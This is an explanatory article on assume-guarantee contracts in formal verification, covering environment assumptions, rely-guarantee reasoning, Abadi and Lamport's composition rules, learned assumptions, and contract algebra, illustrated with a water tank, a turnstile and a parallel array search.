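# Assume-guarantee contracts and explicit environment assumptions

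## What an environment assumption is and why proofs need one

An assume-guarantee contract is a statement of what a program, device or other agent will do and under what conditions. The assumption is the condition on the agent's surroundings, and the guarantee is what the agent does when that condition holds. Computer scientists developed the idea to prove large systems correct one part at a time, and engineers now use it for both software and physical systems such as vehicles.

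The component is the part of a system that someone wants to prove something about. Its environment is everything it interacts with, which may include other components, people, and physical processes such as water running through a pipe.

Few useful claims about a component hold in every possible environment. *Synthesis from Assume-Guarantee Contracts using Skolemized Proofs of Realizability* (Katis, Fedyukovich and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example. A component receives two numbers, x and y. It must output "true" if x is less than or equal to y, and "false" if x is greater than or equal to y. When x equals y, the output would have to be both "true" and "false", so no program can meet the guarantee. If we assume that x and y always differ, a program can meet it with a single comparison.

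### A tank with a drain

Water flows into a 100-litre tank at a varying rate, and a controller reads the level once a minute. If a reading is 90 litres or more, the controller signals a drain to open. The drain opens one minute after the reading and removes 6 litres a minute until a reading falls below 90. The tank starts below 90 litres, and the designer wants a proof that the level always stays below 100.

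The answer depends on the inflow, so nobody can settle this by reading the controller's program alone. Suppose the inflow is never more than 5 litres a minute. In the worst case, the controller reads a level just under the threshold, say 89.9, and does nothing. A minute later the level can be 94.9. That reading triggers the drain, but the drain takes another minute to open, and by then the level can be 99.9. The drain then removes 6 litres a minute while at most 5 come in, so the level falls. It stays below 100 throughout because it was under 90 at the first reading and rose by at most 10 before the drain opened.

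If the inflow is 6 litres a minute, the same unlucky sequence takes the level to 89.9, then 95.9, then 101.9, and the tank overflows even though the controller has followed its program exactly. In a taller tank, the level would stay at almost 102 because the inflow and drain would then cancel out. With an inflow of 7 litres a minute, it would keep rising.

If the inflow is at most q litres a minute, the level when the drain opens is below 90 + 2q, which is where the cap of 5 litres a minute comes from. The cap follows from the threshold and the delays, all of which the designer chose. The proof cannot show whether the upstream pipe ever delivers more than that.

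### Traces, safety and liveness

Claims like these concern behaviour over time, so proving them requires a precise definition of a trace. A trace is a complete record of how the component and its environment behave. For the tank, it gives the level, the inflow and the position of the drain at every step, without end. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property is then a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set.

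Statements of properties rely mainly on the words "always" and "eventually." "Always p" means that p holds at every point of the trace. "Eventually p" means that p holds at some point, with no limit on how late.

A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, any trace that violates a safety property reaches a finite point after which no continuation can satisfy it. "The level is always below 100" is a safety property, since nothing that happens after the level reaches 100 can undo the violation. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, and whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still satisfy it. "After a reading of 90, the drain eventually opens" is a liveness property, because a drain that has been stuck for a year might still open tomorrow. If the drain must open within a minute, the claim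 becomes a safety property, because it has been violated once a minute passes without the drain opening.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Any claim about traces therefore splits into a part that a finite log could refute and a part that no finite log could, though either part may be trivial.

The split applies to assumptions as well as guarantees. "The inflow is always at most 5" is a safety property, and a flow meter could detect a violation in the minute it occurs. A different proof might assume that power eventually returns after a cut. Even a month-long outage would not refute that assumption, because the power could still return later.

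### What happens to the claim when the assumption fails

The designer's theorem about the tank is an implication: if the inflow is always at most 5, then the level is always below 100. An implication is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. A trace on which the inflow reaches 6 therefore cannot be a counterexample to the theorem, even if the level reaches 100.

Meeting a contract only because its assumption is false is called vacuous satisfaction. If the tank is connected to a pipe that always delivers 6 litres a minute, every possible controller satisfies the contract, even one that does nothing. The theorem is still true, but it is no longer useful to the tank's owner.

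A guarantee can still hold when its assumption is false. An inflow of 8 for a single minute, with the tank half empty, does no harm, but the owner can't rely on the proof during that minute.

The word "always" has another odd consequence. Suppose a faulty controller lets the tank overflow on Monday, when the inflow is only 4, and on Friday the inflow briefly reaches 6. The assumption "always at most 5" is false on that trace, so the implication is true and Monday's overflow does not count as a violation. Trying to prove the implication for all traces would still expose the fault, because there is another trace with the same overflow but no surge on Friday (unless the controller could cause the surge itself). But someone judging the controller from that week's log alone would have to pass it. Most people would want a stricter reading, on which the guarantee must hold for at least as long as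 the assumption has held.

### Requirements, specifications and domain knowledge

In the 1990s Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who worked together on requirements for software, set out where assumptions of this kind belong in an engineering argument. Their scheme separates the machine, meaning the computer that someone is going to program, from the environment into which it will go. A requirement, R, is a condition on the environment that the customer wants to see come true. A specification, S, is a condition at the interface between machine and environment that the machine can bring about on its own. Between them lies domain knowledge, E, which covers what is true of the environment regardless of the machine. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation among them as

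E, S ⊢ R

which reads: from the domain knowledge and the specification together, one can deduce the requirement.

For the tank, R is that the level stays below 100. S is that the controller signals the drain whenever a reading is 90 or more. E contains everything else: the readings match the true level, the drain opens a minute after the reading and removes 6 litres a minute, and the inflow never exceeds 5. E is the assumption, R is the guarantee, and S is what the programmer must implement. The University of Waterloo's course page *Terminology*, which takes its definitions from Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper on the scheme, gives "domain knowledge" and "domain assumption" as two names for the same kind of statement.

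In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) work through the example of a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The customer requires that entries never exceed payments. The machine cannot make anybody pay, and it cannot stop a visitor who has pushed the barrier halfway, because from there the barrier swings round by itself. It can only send lock and unlock signals. The argument that it meets the requirement therefore needs facts about the turnstile. One is that pushes and entries alternate, so a machine that keeps pushes from exceeding payments also keeps entries from exceeding them. Another is that nobody can push a locked barrier.

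After the last paid-for visitor pushes, the machine must lock the barrier before the next person pushes, and the programmer can guarantee this only if the next push cannot come too soon. In Jackson and Zave's solution, hydraulic damping in the mechanism ensures that at least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before another push. The machine therefore has 760 milliseconds in which to lock. Like the cap on inflow in the tank example, the damper limits how fast the environment can change, which gives a slow controller time to act. If the damper leaks, people get in free even though the software is still correct.

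In the turnstile example, Jackson and Zave know that the lock works if lock and unlock signals alternate, but not what two lock signals in a row would do. The mechanism might ignore the second one, or break. They therefore state the fact about the lock only for histories in which the signals have alternated, and require alternation in the machine's specification. The assumption about the environment stays usable only if the machine alternates the signals, and this kind of dependence also matters in much harder cases.

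Jackson is careful to use the symbol ⊢ for entailment, which is stronger than implication. R must follow from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment, so E must state everything about the environment that the argument needs. If the relation were only an implication, "E and S imply R" would be one more assertion about the world, and it might be true for reasons nobody had written down.

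Some items on such a list deserve much more trust than others. In *From Worlds to Machines*, Axel van Lamsweerde distinguishes domain properties, which hold by natural law, from assumptions, which may fail. Some of his assumptions are hypotheses about conditions, for example that nobody uses a handbrake below −50 degrees. Others are expectations about how people or devices will behave, which the machine cannot enforce. He also requires the premises to be consistent, because anything follows from a contradiction, so contradictory premises would again make the proof vacuous.

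Van Lamsweerde's main example is a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the engine speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator. The deduction from that assumption is valid, but the assumption is false. The engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so the car may release the brake when the driver wants to stay put. Because the argument states the assumption explicitly, he can find the problem by negating it and asking what could make the negation true.

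### Shielding conditions

The first version of that list omitted "the air conditioning is off", which raises the question of how many such lines a complete list would have. Philosophers of science have a related notion, the shielding condition, which Nancy Cartwright's work in particular made prominent. It is the absence of interference that a regularity needs in order to hold. The tank stays below 100 if the inflow is at most 5, provided that nobody empties a bucket into it, the roof does not leak, no rag blocks the drain and the level sensor has not jammed. One can add each of these conditions to E as it comes to mind, but Jackson, although he requires strict entailment, doubts that this process ever ends. He writes that the environment is usually a piece of the physical world that nobody has formalised, and that any general statement about it may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

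Writing the assumptions down may make the conditions of such a guarantee checkable, or it may mostly record the ones somebody happened to think of. It is also unclear what the guarantee still establishes if the agent it covers can break those conditions. Jackson's definition should rule this out, because E holds whatever the machine does. But he also observes that a new system almost always changes its surroundings, that E must describe the surroundings as they will be once the system is running, and that people predict such changes badly where traffic or human habits are involved. A tank controller that also ran the inlet pump could more directly make its own assumption false.

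### From preconditions to design by contract

Attaching conditions to claims about programs is nearly as old as programming. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, a lecture at the Collège de France, traces the practice to papers by Alan Turing (1949), Robert Floyd (1967) and Tony Hoare (1969). The notation that lasted came from Hoare's paper, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which uses P{Q}R to mean that if the assertion P, called the precondition, is true before program Q starts, then R will be true when Q finishes.

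"When Q finishes" is a condition too, and it is easy to overlook. Hoare's example program uses repeated subtraction to divide x by y, and he proves the result correct without any precondition. If y is zero, the program subtracts zero forever, and the theorem holds vacuously because the program never finishes. Hoare acknowledges that his rules give no basis for proving that a program stops.

Hoare also saw early that written assumptions help when a program is moved between machines. Computers differ in what they do when a sum is too large to store. On a toy machine whose only integers are 0 to 3, adding 1 to 3 may halt the program, give 3 again, or wrap round to 0. Hoare says a programmer whose proof needs one of these behaviours must state it explicitly as a precondition. Anyone who later moves the program to a different machine can then find every place in the proof that depends on it.

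Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, turned preconditions into a practical programming method. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains the method with the example of a Paris courier. The client pays 100 francs and hands over a parcel that weighs at most 5 kilograms and measures no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the parcel weighs 6 kilograms, the courier doesn't have to deliver it. In the same way, the contract doesn't require anything of a routine, Meyer's term for a callable piece of program, when the routine's precondition fails. A failed precondition is a bug in the calling program. If the precondition holds and the result is still wrong, the bug is in the routine.

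Meyer concluded that a routine should not test its own precondition, which many programmers found uncomfortable. The usual advice at the time was to check everything everywhere, but he thought the extra checks added complexity and therefore more places for things to go wrong. He wanted each condition to be the responsibility of one party. To make this fair to the caller, he added a "No Hidden Clauses" rule, under which a client who meets the stated conditions is entitled to the result and nobody may add conditions later. Jackson's entailment also requires a complete list of conditions, a requirement that is much easier to meet between two pieces of software than between a controller and a water supply.

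A precondition has to hold only just before a call, and if it fails, a programmer can fix the calling code. The assumption that the tank's inflow stays within its limit has to hold for as long as the controller runs. If a second program controls the pump that feeds the tank, the proof that this program keeps the inflow low may well assume, in turn, that the level stays below 100.

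## Proof rules for components that rely on each other

The proofs for the tank controller and the pump program each assume what the other is meant to establish. An engineer would like to combine the proofs and drop both assumptions. This is sometimes valid, depending on the kind of claim and on exactly how each proof states its assumptions.

In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1993) explain the difficulty: a component owes nothing once its surroundings misbehave, and those surroundings include all the other components. Proof rules for this situation exist for programs that share memory and for components that exchange messages or signals.

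### Checking one proof against another program

When two processes (programs that run side by side) can write to the same variable, the result may depend on how their steps interleave. Testing gives weak protection against mistakes, because the interleaving that exposes one may never occur. *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I* (Owicki and Gries, 1976) therefore extended Hoare's method of assertions to such programs.

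In their smallest example, a variable x starts at 0. Process A adds 1 and process B adds 2, each in one uninterruptible step, so x should end at 3. The proof of each process has to allow for the other having already acted:

- Before A acts, x is 0 or 2. Afterwards it is 1 or 3.
- Before B acts, x is 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 2 or 3.

When both processes have finished, x is 1 or 3 by A's proof and 2 or 3 by B's, so it is 3. This conclusion is valid only if neither process can falsify an assertion in the other's proof. Owicki and Gries call such proofs interference-free. To check B's effect on A's proof, first suppose A has not yet acted and B is about to. Then x is 0 or 2, and also 0 or 1, so it is 0. B changes it to 2, and the assertion before A is still true. If A has already acted, x is 1, B changes it to 3, and the assertion after A is still true. Two similar checks cover A's effect on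 B's proof.

The result depends on each step running without interruption. If A reads x, pauses, and then writes its answer, B can add 2 during the pause and A will overwrite the 2 with a 1. Owicki and Gries therefore require that an ordinary assignment contain at most one reference to a variable that another process can change.

Assertions about x alone are not enough if both processes add 2. The final value should be 4, but when x is 2, either process could have acted, so the assertions can't rule out 2 as the final value. The proof therefore needs auxiliary variables, which record what each process has done. The original program never reads them, so they can be deleted once the proof is complete.

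The number of checks grows quickly. Ten processes with 20 assertions and 20 assignments each would need 36,000 checks, because each of the 200 assignments must preserve the 180 assertions in the other nine proofs. Most of these checks are trivial and a machine can do them, since an assignment to y cannot affect an assertion about x. An alternative is to merge all the processes into one sequential program, but according to *Formal Justification of the Rely-Guarantee Paradigm*, the number of conditions to prove then grows exponentially with the number of components.

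The timing of the checks is a more serious problem. Nobody can do them until every process has its code and its proof, and a failure at that stage may mean rewriting work that looked finished.

### Rely and guarantee conditions

Cliff Jones, a British computer scientist, wanted programmers to be able to settle these questions before writing the code. Jones (1981), in *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference*, gave a proof rule for tasks that can change each other's variables. Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, sets out the method with examples. It adds two conditions to the usual precondition and postcondition, so that a specification has four parts:

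- The precondition describes the state in which the process may start.
- The rely condition limits what other processes may do to the shared variables.
- The guarantee condition limits what this process may do to them.
- The postcondition relates the final state to the initial one.

Rely and guarantee conditions compare an earlier state with a later one, and a prime marks a variable's later value. The condition x′ = x means that x does not change, and t′ ≤ t means that t does not increase. A rely condition must hold when nothing changes, and if it holds for each of two consecutive changes, it must also hold for their combined effect. Both requirements are needed because the other processes may take any number of steps, including none, between two steps of this one.

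If a specification has no rely condition, Jones takes it to mean that no other process changes the shared variables. Ordinary proofs about single programs had always depended on this unstated assumption. If other processes break the rely condition, the specification no longer constrains the program, just as a routine has no obligations under Meyer's contracts when its precondition fails.

A programmer can use a rely condition to check whether each assertion in a proof is stable, meaning that no change the condition allows can make it false. If other processes may only increase x, then "x is at least 5" is stable and "x equals 5" is not. A proof that uses only stable assertions remains valid under any interference the rely condition allows, however the other programs are implemented.

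To prove that two processes running in parallel meet an overall specification, one shows that:

1. each process's rely condition permits every outside change that the overall rely condition permits;
2. each process's guarantee implies the other's rely condition;
3. each guarantee implies the overall guarantee;
4. the overall precondition implies both preconditions;
5. the two postconditions, together with an invariant that every permitted step preserves, imply the overall postcondition.

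The second condition discharges the assumptions that the processes make about each other. It compares two short formulas, and a team can check it before writing either program. The example with ten processes needs 90 such comparisons. Each of the 200 assertions then needs one stability check against its own process's rely condition, and each of the 200 assignments needs one check against its own process's guarantee. The total is 490 checks instead of 36,000. A programmer who rewrites one process has to repeat only the checks for that process, as long as its four conditions stay the same.

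This saving reduces precision. A rely condition records which changes may occur, but not their order, their number or who makes them. Suppose x starts at 0, two processes each add 1 to it, and each relies only on the other making no change except adding 1. The rely condition allows any number of additions, so we can prove for each process only that x ends at 1 or more. Proving that x ends at exactly 2 again requires auxiliary variables.

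### A search shared between two processes

Jones's main example is a search through an array for the first position whose entry passes some test. If no entry passes, the answer is the array's length plus one. Suppose the array has ten positions, and the entries at 6 and 7 pass.

One process checks the even positions in order, starting at 2, and the other checks the odd positions, starting at 1. Each process has a bound that only it may write but both may read. Both bounds start at 11. A process continues while its position is below the smaller of the two bounds. When it finds an entry that passes, it sets its bound to that position and stops.

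The even process will find position 6 and lower its bound to 6. If the odd process has only reached position 7 by then, it reads the 6 and stops without checking position 7. If it was faster, it has already found position 7 and lowered its own bound to 7. Either way, the smaller bound is 6, the right answer.

The even process relies on the array entries at even positions not changing, nothing else writing its bound, and the other bound never rising. It guarantees that whenever it changes its own bound, the new value is lower and is a position whose entry passes. The conditions for the odd process are the same, with "odd" and "even" swapped. Neither process writes to the array, so each guarantee covers what the other process relies on.

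The even process must establish that no passing entry at an even position lies below the smaller bound. When it stops, it has checked every even position below that bound. The other process may still be running, but it can only lower its bound. This can only reduce the positions the conclusion covers, so the conclusion remains true. If a process could write 4 in its bound and later restore 11, the argument would fail. The other process might reach position 5, read the 4 and stop, and neither process would check position 7.

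Once both processes have stopped, no entry at a position below the smaller bound passes. By the two guarantees, the smaller bound is either the position of a passing entry or still 11, so it is the answer to the search.

Jones first tried a single shared bound, which allows an error. Both processes could read the bound as 11, after which the even one writes 6 and the odd one, acting on its outdated reading, writes 7. This raises the bound, which violates the guarantee, so the error appears as a step the programmer cannot prove. Jones gives two fixes. A third task can hold the bound and compare every proposed value with the current one before lowering it, or each process can have its own bound.

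The second solution also exposed a limit of the method. The original rely condition was that the shared bound never rises. With separate bounds, each process must also rely on no other process writing to its own bound, which does not follow from the original condition. Jones therefore had to prove again that the two processes were compatible. He found this easy, but changing how a program stores its data can require a new proof of compatibility even when the specifications had already been proved compatible.

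The search has become a standard exercise. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory FindP*, a computer-checked treatment of its safety, lists earlier versions going back to 1969. Owicki and Gries also proved the search correct with their own, older method. The other process could have invalidated only one clause in each of their proofs, so their method is hardly any more work on a program this small.

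### Later work on shared memory

In 1983 Jones showed that the method worked only for a narrow class of problems, and it could not yet handle deadlock, in which processes wait for one another forever. Coleman and Jones later proved that a set of rely-guarantee rules was sound, including for proving that programs finish, for a language in which processes can interrupt each other at a very fine grain.

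At that granularity, even simple expressions cause trouble. In a program that runs alone, the branch after "if x is positive" can assume that x is positive, but not if another process can change x just after the test. Similarly, x + x may be odd, because the two reads of x may return different values. Hayes, Jones and Meinicke (2024) treat this as a general problem of copying expressions from a program into a proof, and use rely conditions to say when copying is safe. For example, if other processes can only increase x, the branch can still assume that x is positive.

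Separation logic divides shared memory into disjoint parts, each with an owner, and a process may access only the parts it owns. Processes therefore cannot interfere with each other, and a proof about one process need not mention the rest of memory. Ownership can pass from one process to another, for example when one fills a buffer and hands it over.

*Concurrency, Rely/Guarantee and Separation Logic* (Jones, 2014) repeats a proposal to use separation logic for proving that programs are free of races and rely-guarantee for programs that race on purpose. The parallel search races on purpose, since each process reads a bound that the other may be writing. Real programs often avoid races in some parts and race on purpose in others, and several logics since 2007, beginning with RGSep, combine the two approaches. They use ownership to describe private memory and rely and guarantee conditions for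 shared memory, so only assertions about shared memory need a stability check.

### Components that exchange messages

Many components share no memory and affect each other only through messages or signals. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, specify each such process by a pair of assertions, similar to a precondition and a postcondition. The process must satisfy its assertion up to the present moment if its environment has satisfied the other assertion up to the moment before.

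Amir Pnueli, who brought temporal logic into computer science, wrote specifications of this kind in 1984 as a triple:

⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩

This means that whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies A, the system also satisfies P. The simplest rule for two components uses the triple twice:

from ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, conclude ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

The symbol ∥ means running the two together, and "true" is the empty assumption, which every environment satisfies. For the tank, A is the assumption that the inflow never exceeds 5 litres a minute, and P is the property that the level stays below 100. If the pump can never deliver more than 5 litres a minute, whatever happens at the tank, the second triple holds and the controller's assumption is proved. The reasoning isn't circular because it goes only from the pump to the tank.

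The rule is attractive for automatic verification. A model checker is a program that explores every state a finite model can reach, and the number of states multiplies as components are combined. Two components with a thousand states each can have a million joint states, and a third of the same size can bring the total to a billion. Giannakopoulou, in *Automating Compositional Verification*, a tutorial from NASA's Ames Research Center, gives this growth as the reason for checking components separately. If A is much simpler than M₂, checking M₁ with A takes far less work than checking the whole system.

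### When circular reasoning works

If the pump can deliver 8 litres a minute and its software keeps the flow down only while the level is below 100, its guarantee depends on the tank's, and the one-way rule no longer applies. In *A Logical View of Composition*, Abadi and Plotkin (1993) point out that a tempting rule for such cases is not sound in general: if the first component delivers M₁ assuming M₂, and the second delivers M₂ assuming M₁, then together they deliver both. The two premises show only that M₁ and M₂ are either both true or both false.

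In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1995) illustrate the problem with two tiny processes. One holds a variable c, the other a variable d, and both variables start at 0. The first process repeatedly copies d into c, and the second repeatedly copies c into d.

Suppose two processes each have a variable that starts at 0, and each repeatedly copies the other's variable into its own. Each process guarantees that its variable will always be 0 if the other's always is, and when they run together, both variables do stay at 0. Each also guarantees that its variable will eventually be 1 if the other's eventually is, but when they run together, neither variable ever becomes 1. Similarly, if two programs each send a message only after receiving one, each will eventually send if the other eventually does, but together they wait forever.

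The "always" version is a safety property, so any violation has a first moment. If either variable ever left 0, one would have to leave first, or both at once, and the process responsible would have violated its guarantee while its assumption still held. Violations of the "eventually" version, which Abadi and Lamport call "sins of omission", do not happen at any particular instant.

To turn this into a proof, they interpret the contract more strictly than a plain implication. If the assumption has held for the first n states of a trace, the guarantee must hold for the first n + 1. The argument then goes step by step:

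1. With n = 0, nothing has to be assumed, so both guarantees hold in the first state.
2. Suppose both guarantees have held for the first n states. Each guarantee is the other's assumption, so both assumptions have held that long too.
3. By the contracts, both guarantees hold for the first n + 1 states.
4. By induction, they hold at every state.

The same argument works for the tank and the pump. If the inflow has been at most 5 up to some moment, the controller keeps the level below 100 until a minute after that moment, because water takes time to accumulate. The pump program sets the flow for the next minute from the readings it already has. If the tank starts below 90 and the pump starts at 5 or less, neither can be the first to fail.

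The extra step is essential because, without it, two processes that both jumped to 7 in the same instant would satisfy their contracts. Each variable would have to stay at 0 only for as long as the other one did, and neither would have failed before the other. A component that breaks its guarantee only in response to its environment already meets the stricter requirement, because no component can react in zero time.

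The induction doesn't work for "eventually 1" because no finite sequence of zeros violates it. Abadi and Lamport therefore require the environment assumption to be a safety property and move any assumption that the environment eventually does something into the guarantee. For example, a controller's guarantee would be that the drain eventually opens if the power eventually returns, and a separate argument would have to show that the power returns.

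### The composition theorem and its use

Abadi and Lamport's general theorem covers any number of components. Let E be the assumption about everything outside the system and M the guarantee for the system as a whole. The proof has two main parts:

- E, together with all the components' guarantees, implies each component's own assumption.
- E, together with all the components' guarantees, implies M.

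The components together then satisfy M under the assumption E. The first part may use only the safety portions of E and the guarantees, and the safety portion of M must hold one step longer than E. Without such restrictions on timing, a component could take its own guarantee as its assumption, and the rule would prove any property of that component.

*Conjoining Specifications* also has a more useful example than the two copying processes. Two processes find the greatest common divisor of a and b by repeated subtraction. One replaces a with a − b whenever a is larger, and the other replaces b with b − a whenever b is larger. In a realistic implementation, the first process copies b into private storage before subtracting, and the copy could be out of date. If a is 12 and the process copies b when it is 8, but b then falls to 5, the process subtracts 8 instead of 5. The implementation is correct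 if b never changes while a is larger than b. The other process satisfies this assumption because it changes b only when b is larger, and it relies in turn on a never changing while b is larger. Each proof needs one simple fact about the other process and can ignore the rest of its code.

By 1995 Abadi and Lamport had applied the composition theorem only to toy examples. A related theorem, for splitting up a system whose parts are all known, had been used to verify a multiplier circuit. They thought this kind of theorem was enough for most practical purposes, because people usually specify a component for one particular system and don't need a general contract. Lamport later became even more sceptical and titled a paper *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*.

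Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, tried assume-guarantee reasoning on large verification problems and reported that people still had to do the hard part. Success depended critically on building suitable abstractions, which are simplified stand-ins for the other components. If the stand-in allows too much, the proof fails, and if it includes every detail, the proof becomes as large as the one it was meant to avoid.

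### Letting a program find the assumption

One response is to compute the assumption. In *Quotient for Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Íncer Romeo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues ask for the weakest assumption about the environment under which a given component has a given property. This assumption rules out exactly the environments that would cause a violation.

For a finite model, a program can find the assumption by working backwards. It marks every state in which the property has failed, and then every state from which the component could reach a failure without further action by the environment. The assumption must exclude every sequence of environment actions that could lead to a marked state. If no such sequence exists, the component is correct in every environment, but if the starting state is marked, the component could fail in any environment.

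Jackson and Zave's turnstile can illustrate the result. Suppose that any repeated lock or unlock signal may break the mechanism, and the property is that the mechanism never breaks. The weakest assumption is then that lock and unlock signals alternate, which is the condition they wrote by hand.

The weakest assumption is not always this simple. For the tank, the cap of 5 litres a minute also rules out brief, harmless surges. The weakest assumption would allow every inflow history that keeps the level below 100. That amounts to a description of how the tank and controller behave, so it would be of little use as a simple stand-in.

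Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, had the computer learn an assumption that is good enough for the system in question. They used L*, an algorithm that learns a finite automaton (a simple machine that accepts some sequences of actions and rejects others) by asking questions. Some questions are about a single sequence, and others are about a complete guess. A model checker answers both kinds, as follows:

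1. L* asks whether particular sequences of actions are safe for the first component. For the turnstile, "lock, unlock" is safe and "lock, lock" is not.
2. From the answers, L* proposes an assumption A.
3. The model checker tests whether the first component satisfies the property under A. If it does not, A admits a harmful sequence. L* receives that sequence as a counterexample and revises its guess.
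4. If the first test succeeds, the model checker tests whether the second component satisfies A. If it does, the one-way rule applies and the property holds for the whole system.
5. If the second component can produce a sequence outside A, the model checker tries that sequence on the first component. If it causes a violation, the system has a real fault. If it is harmless, A was too strict, and L* revises it.

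Each revision brings the guess closer to the weakest assumption, and once the procedure reaches it, the tests must give a definite answer. The procedure can also stop much earlier. If the turnstile's controller only ever sends a few patterns of signals, an assumption that covers those patterns may be enough. The procedure finds the assumption itself and tests the second component against it, so no one has to supply the assumption or take it on trust.

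The first reports on how much computation the method needs were encouraging. Alur, Madhusudan and Nam (2005) built it into the model checker NuSMV and found significant savings. *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, by Nam and Alur, then automated the choice of how to divide the system. Chen, Farzan and colleagues looked for the smallest assumption that would suffice. The number of queries their algorithm makes grows with the square of the product of two automata's sizes, whereas the most recent previous algorithm could need exponentially many. Their algorithm was also much faster in their experiments.

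According to the thesis *Automating and evaluating assume-guarantee reasoning*, writing assumptions by hand had been so laborious that few people had evaluated the approach. Once a program could generate them, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) made a broader comparison in *Breaking up is hard to do*, with less favourable results. They tried every way of dividing each of a set of example systems in two. They could verify a larger system than by checking everything at once in only a few cases, and it was only slightly larger. Learning removes the work of writing assumptions by hand, but it cannot produce a simple assumption where two components depend on each other in complicated ways.

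### Assumptions about the world outside

Within a system, these rules can turn an assumption into something a person or a program checks. When the guarantee of one verified component implies the assumption of another, the final theorem no longer includes that assumption. For the same reason, when engineers compose two contracts, each guarantee relaxes the other contract's assumption. But E, the assumption about everything outside the system, appears in both the premises and the conclusion of the composition theorem, so dividing the system into more components does not remove it.

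Jones's parallel search has such an assumption in its overall rely condition, which is that nothing changes the array during the search. The two search processes only read the array, so they cannot break the condition, but some other program might. For programs that run alone, Jones makes the operating system responsible for preventing such interference. One could verify the operating system too, but that proof would rest on assumptions about the hardware.

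Abadi and Lamport give an example from a lower level, a digital circuit that expects a 0 or a 1 on each input line. If a line carries a voltage halfway between them, the circuit may produce an output outside its intended range, so the specification has to assume that such inputs don't occur. A proof about whatever drives the line might discharge that assumption, but it would require its own assumptions about temperature, power supply and manufacture.

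Some outer assumptions concern the mathematical model. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) lists several kinds of extra condition that a proof may need, including laws of nature, such as time never running backwards, and assumptions about how the formalism represents reality. One of its proofs joins two queues, each with room for N items, into a larger queue with room for 2N + 1. In the notation used there, the proof works only if no two components change their outputs in the same step. Someone who builds the queues has to decide whether the hardware meets this condition or whether a different model would be safer.

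In 2003 Ian Hayes, Michael Jackson and Cliff Jones extended rely conditions to software that controls physical equipment, with a sluice gate as their example. They start from what should happen in the physical world, write down what the designer relies on the equipment to do, and derive the controller's specification from both. This puts the domain knowledge of Jackson's earlier scheme into the form of a rely condition. For the tank, if the state includes a clock, the cap on the inflow becomes

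level′ − level ≤ 5 × (time′ − time)

which says that the level never rises by more than 5 litres for each minute that passes. The condition has the properties Jones requires. It holds when no time has passed, and if it holds over two successive periods it holds over both together. A programmer can use it in a proof exactly like the condition that a bound never rises. In the search, though, a second program guarantees that its bound never rises, and one can prove that it does. No such proof exists for the pipe, so the designer must rely on measurements, on the supplier's word or on a valve that limits the flow.

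The rules also assume that a component does not control its environment. Abadi and Lamport argue that, under this assumption, a plain implication and their stricter contract permit the same implementations. The implication is more lenient when the guarantee fails first, as in the tank's week with an overflow on Monday and a surge on Friday. To exploit this, a component would have to know that the environment was going to fail, which they consider impossible without control of the environment. A tank controller that also ran the inlet pump could cause Friday's surge itself, satisfying the implication but not the stricter contract. If the controller caused the surge before the overflow, neither version would count the overflow as a violation.

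## Contracts as mathematical objects in the design of physical systems

The proof rules for programs work best when one team can examine every part of a system. Car and aircraft manufacturers rarely can, because they buy whole subsystems from other companies, and they often discover mismatches only at assembly. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2008 market survey in which 63% of automotive integration and testing tasks were late.

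The European research project SPEEDS tried to give these companies specifications they could exchange and combine. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) supplied the mathematics in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, which treats a contract as a single object made of two sets and defines operations for comparing and combining contracts. According to *The Quotient in Preorder Theories* (2020), Negulescu had already introduced this algebra for concurrent programs, and later work extended it to engineered systems of any kind.

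### A pair of sets of traces

A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of traces that satisfy the assumption and G is the set of traces that satisfy the guarantee. A component is the set of traces it can take part in. When two components run together, only the traces that both allow can happen, so the combined system is the intersection of the two sets.

For the tank controller, A contains every trace on which the inflow never exceeds 5 litres a minute, and G contains every trace on which the level stays below 100. Two definitions then say who meets the contract:

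- An environment is valid if all its traces lie in A.
- An implementation is valid if each of its traces lies in G or outside A.

The second definition is the implication from the tank designer's theorem, so it also allows vacuous satisfaction.

Two contracts can therefore have different guarantees and still accept the same components. "The level stays below 100" and "the level stays below 100 or the inflow exceeds 5 at some point" are interchangeable if both contracts assume that the inflow never exceeds 5. To get a standard form, theorists replace G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of all traces outside A. The result is called a saturated contract, and all the formulas below use this form.

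One contract refines another if it has a weaker assumption and a stronger guarantee. In symbols, (A, G) refines (A′, G′) if A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′. For example, a controller contract that assumes an inflow of at most 5 and guarantees a level below 100 refines one that assumes an inflow of at most 4 and guarantees a level below 110. Refining one component's contract also refines the contract of the whole system, so a manufacturer can replace a controller that meets the second contract with one that meets the first without checking the other parts again.

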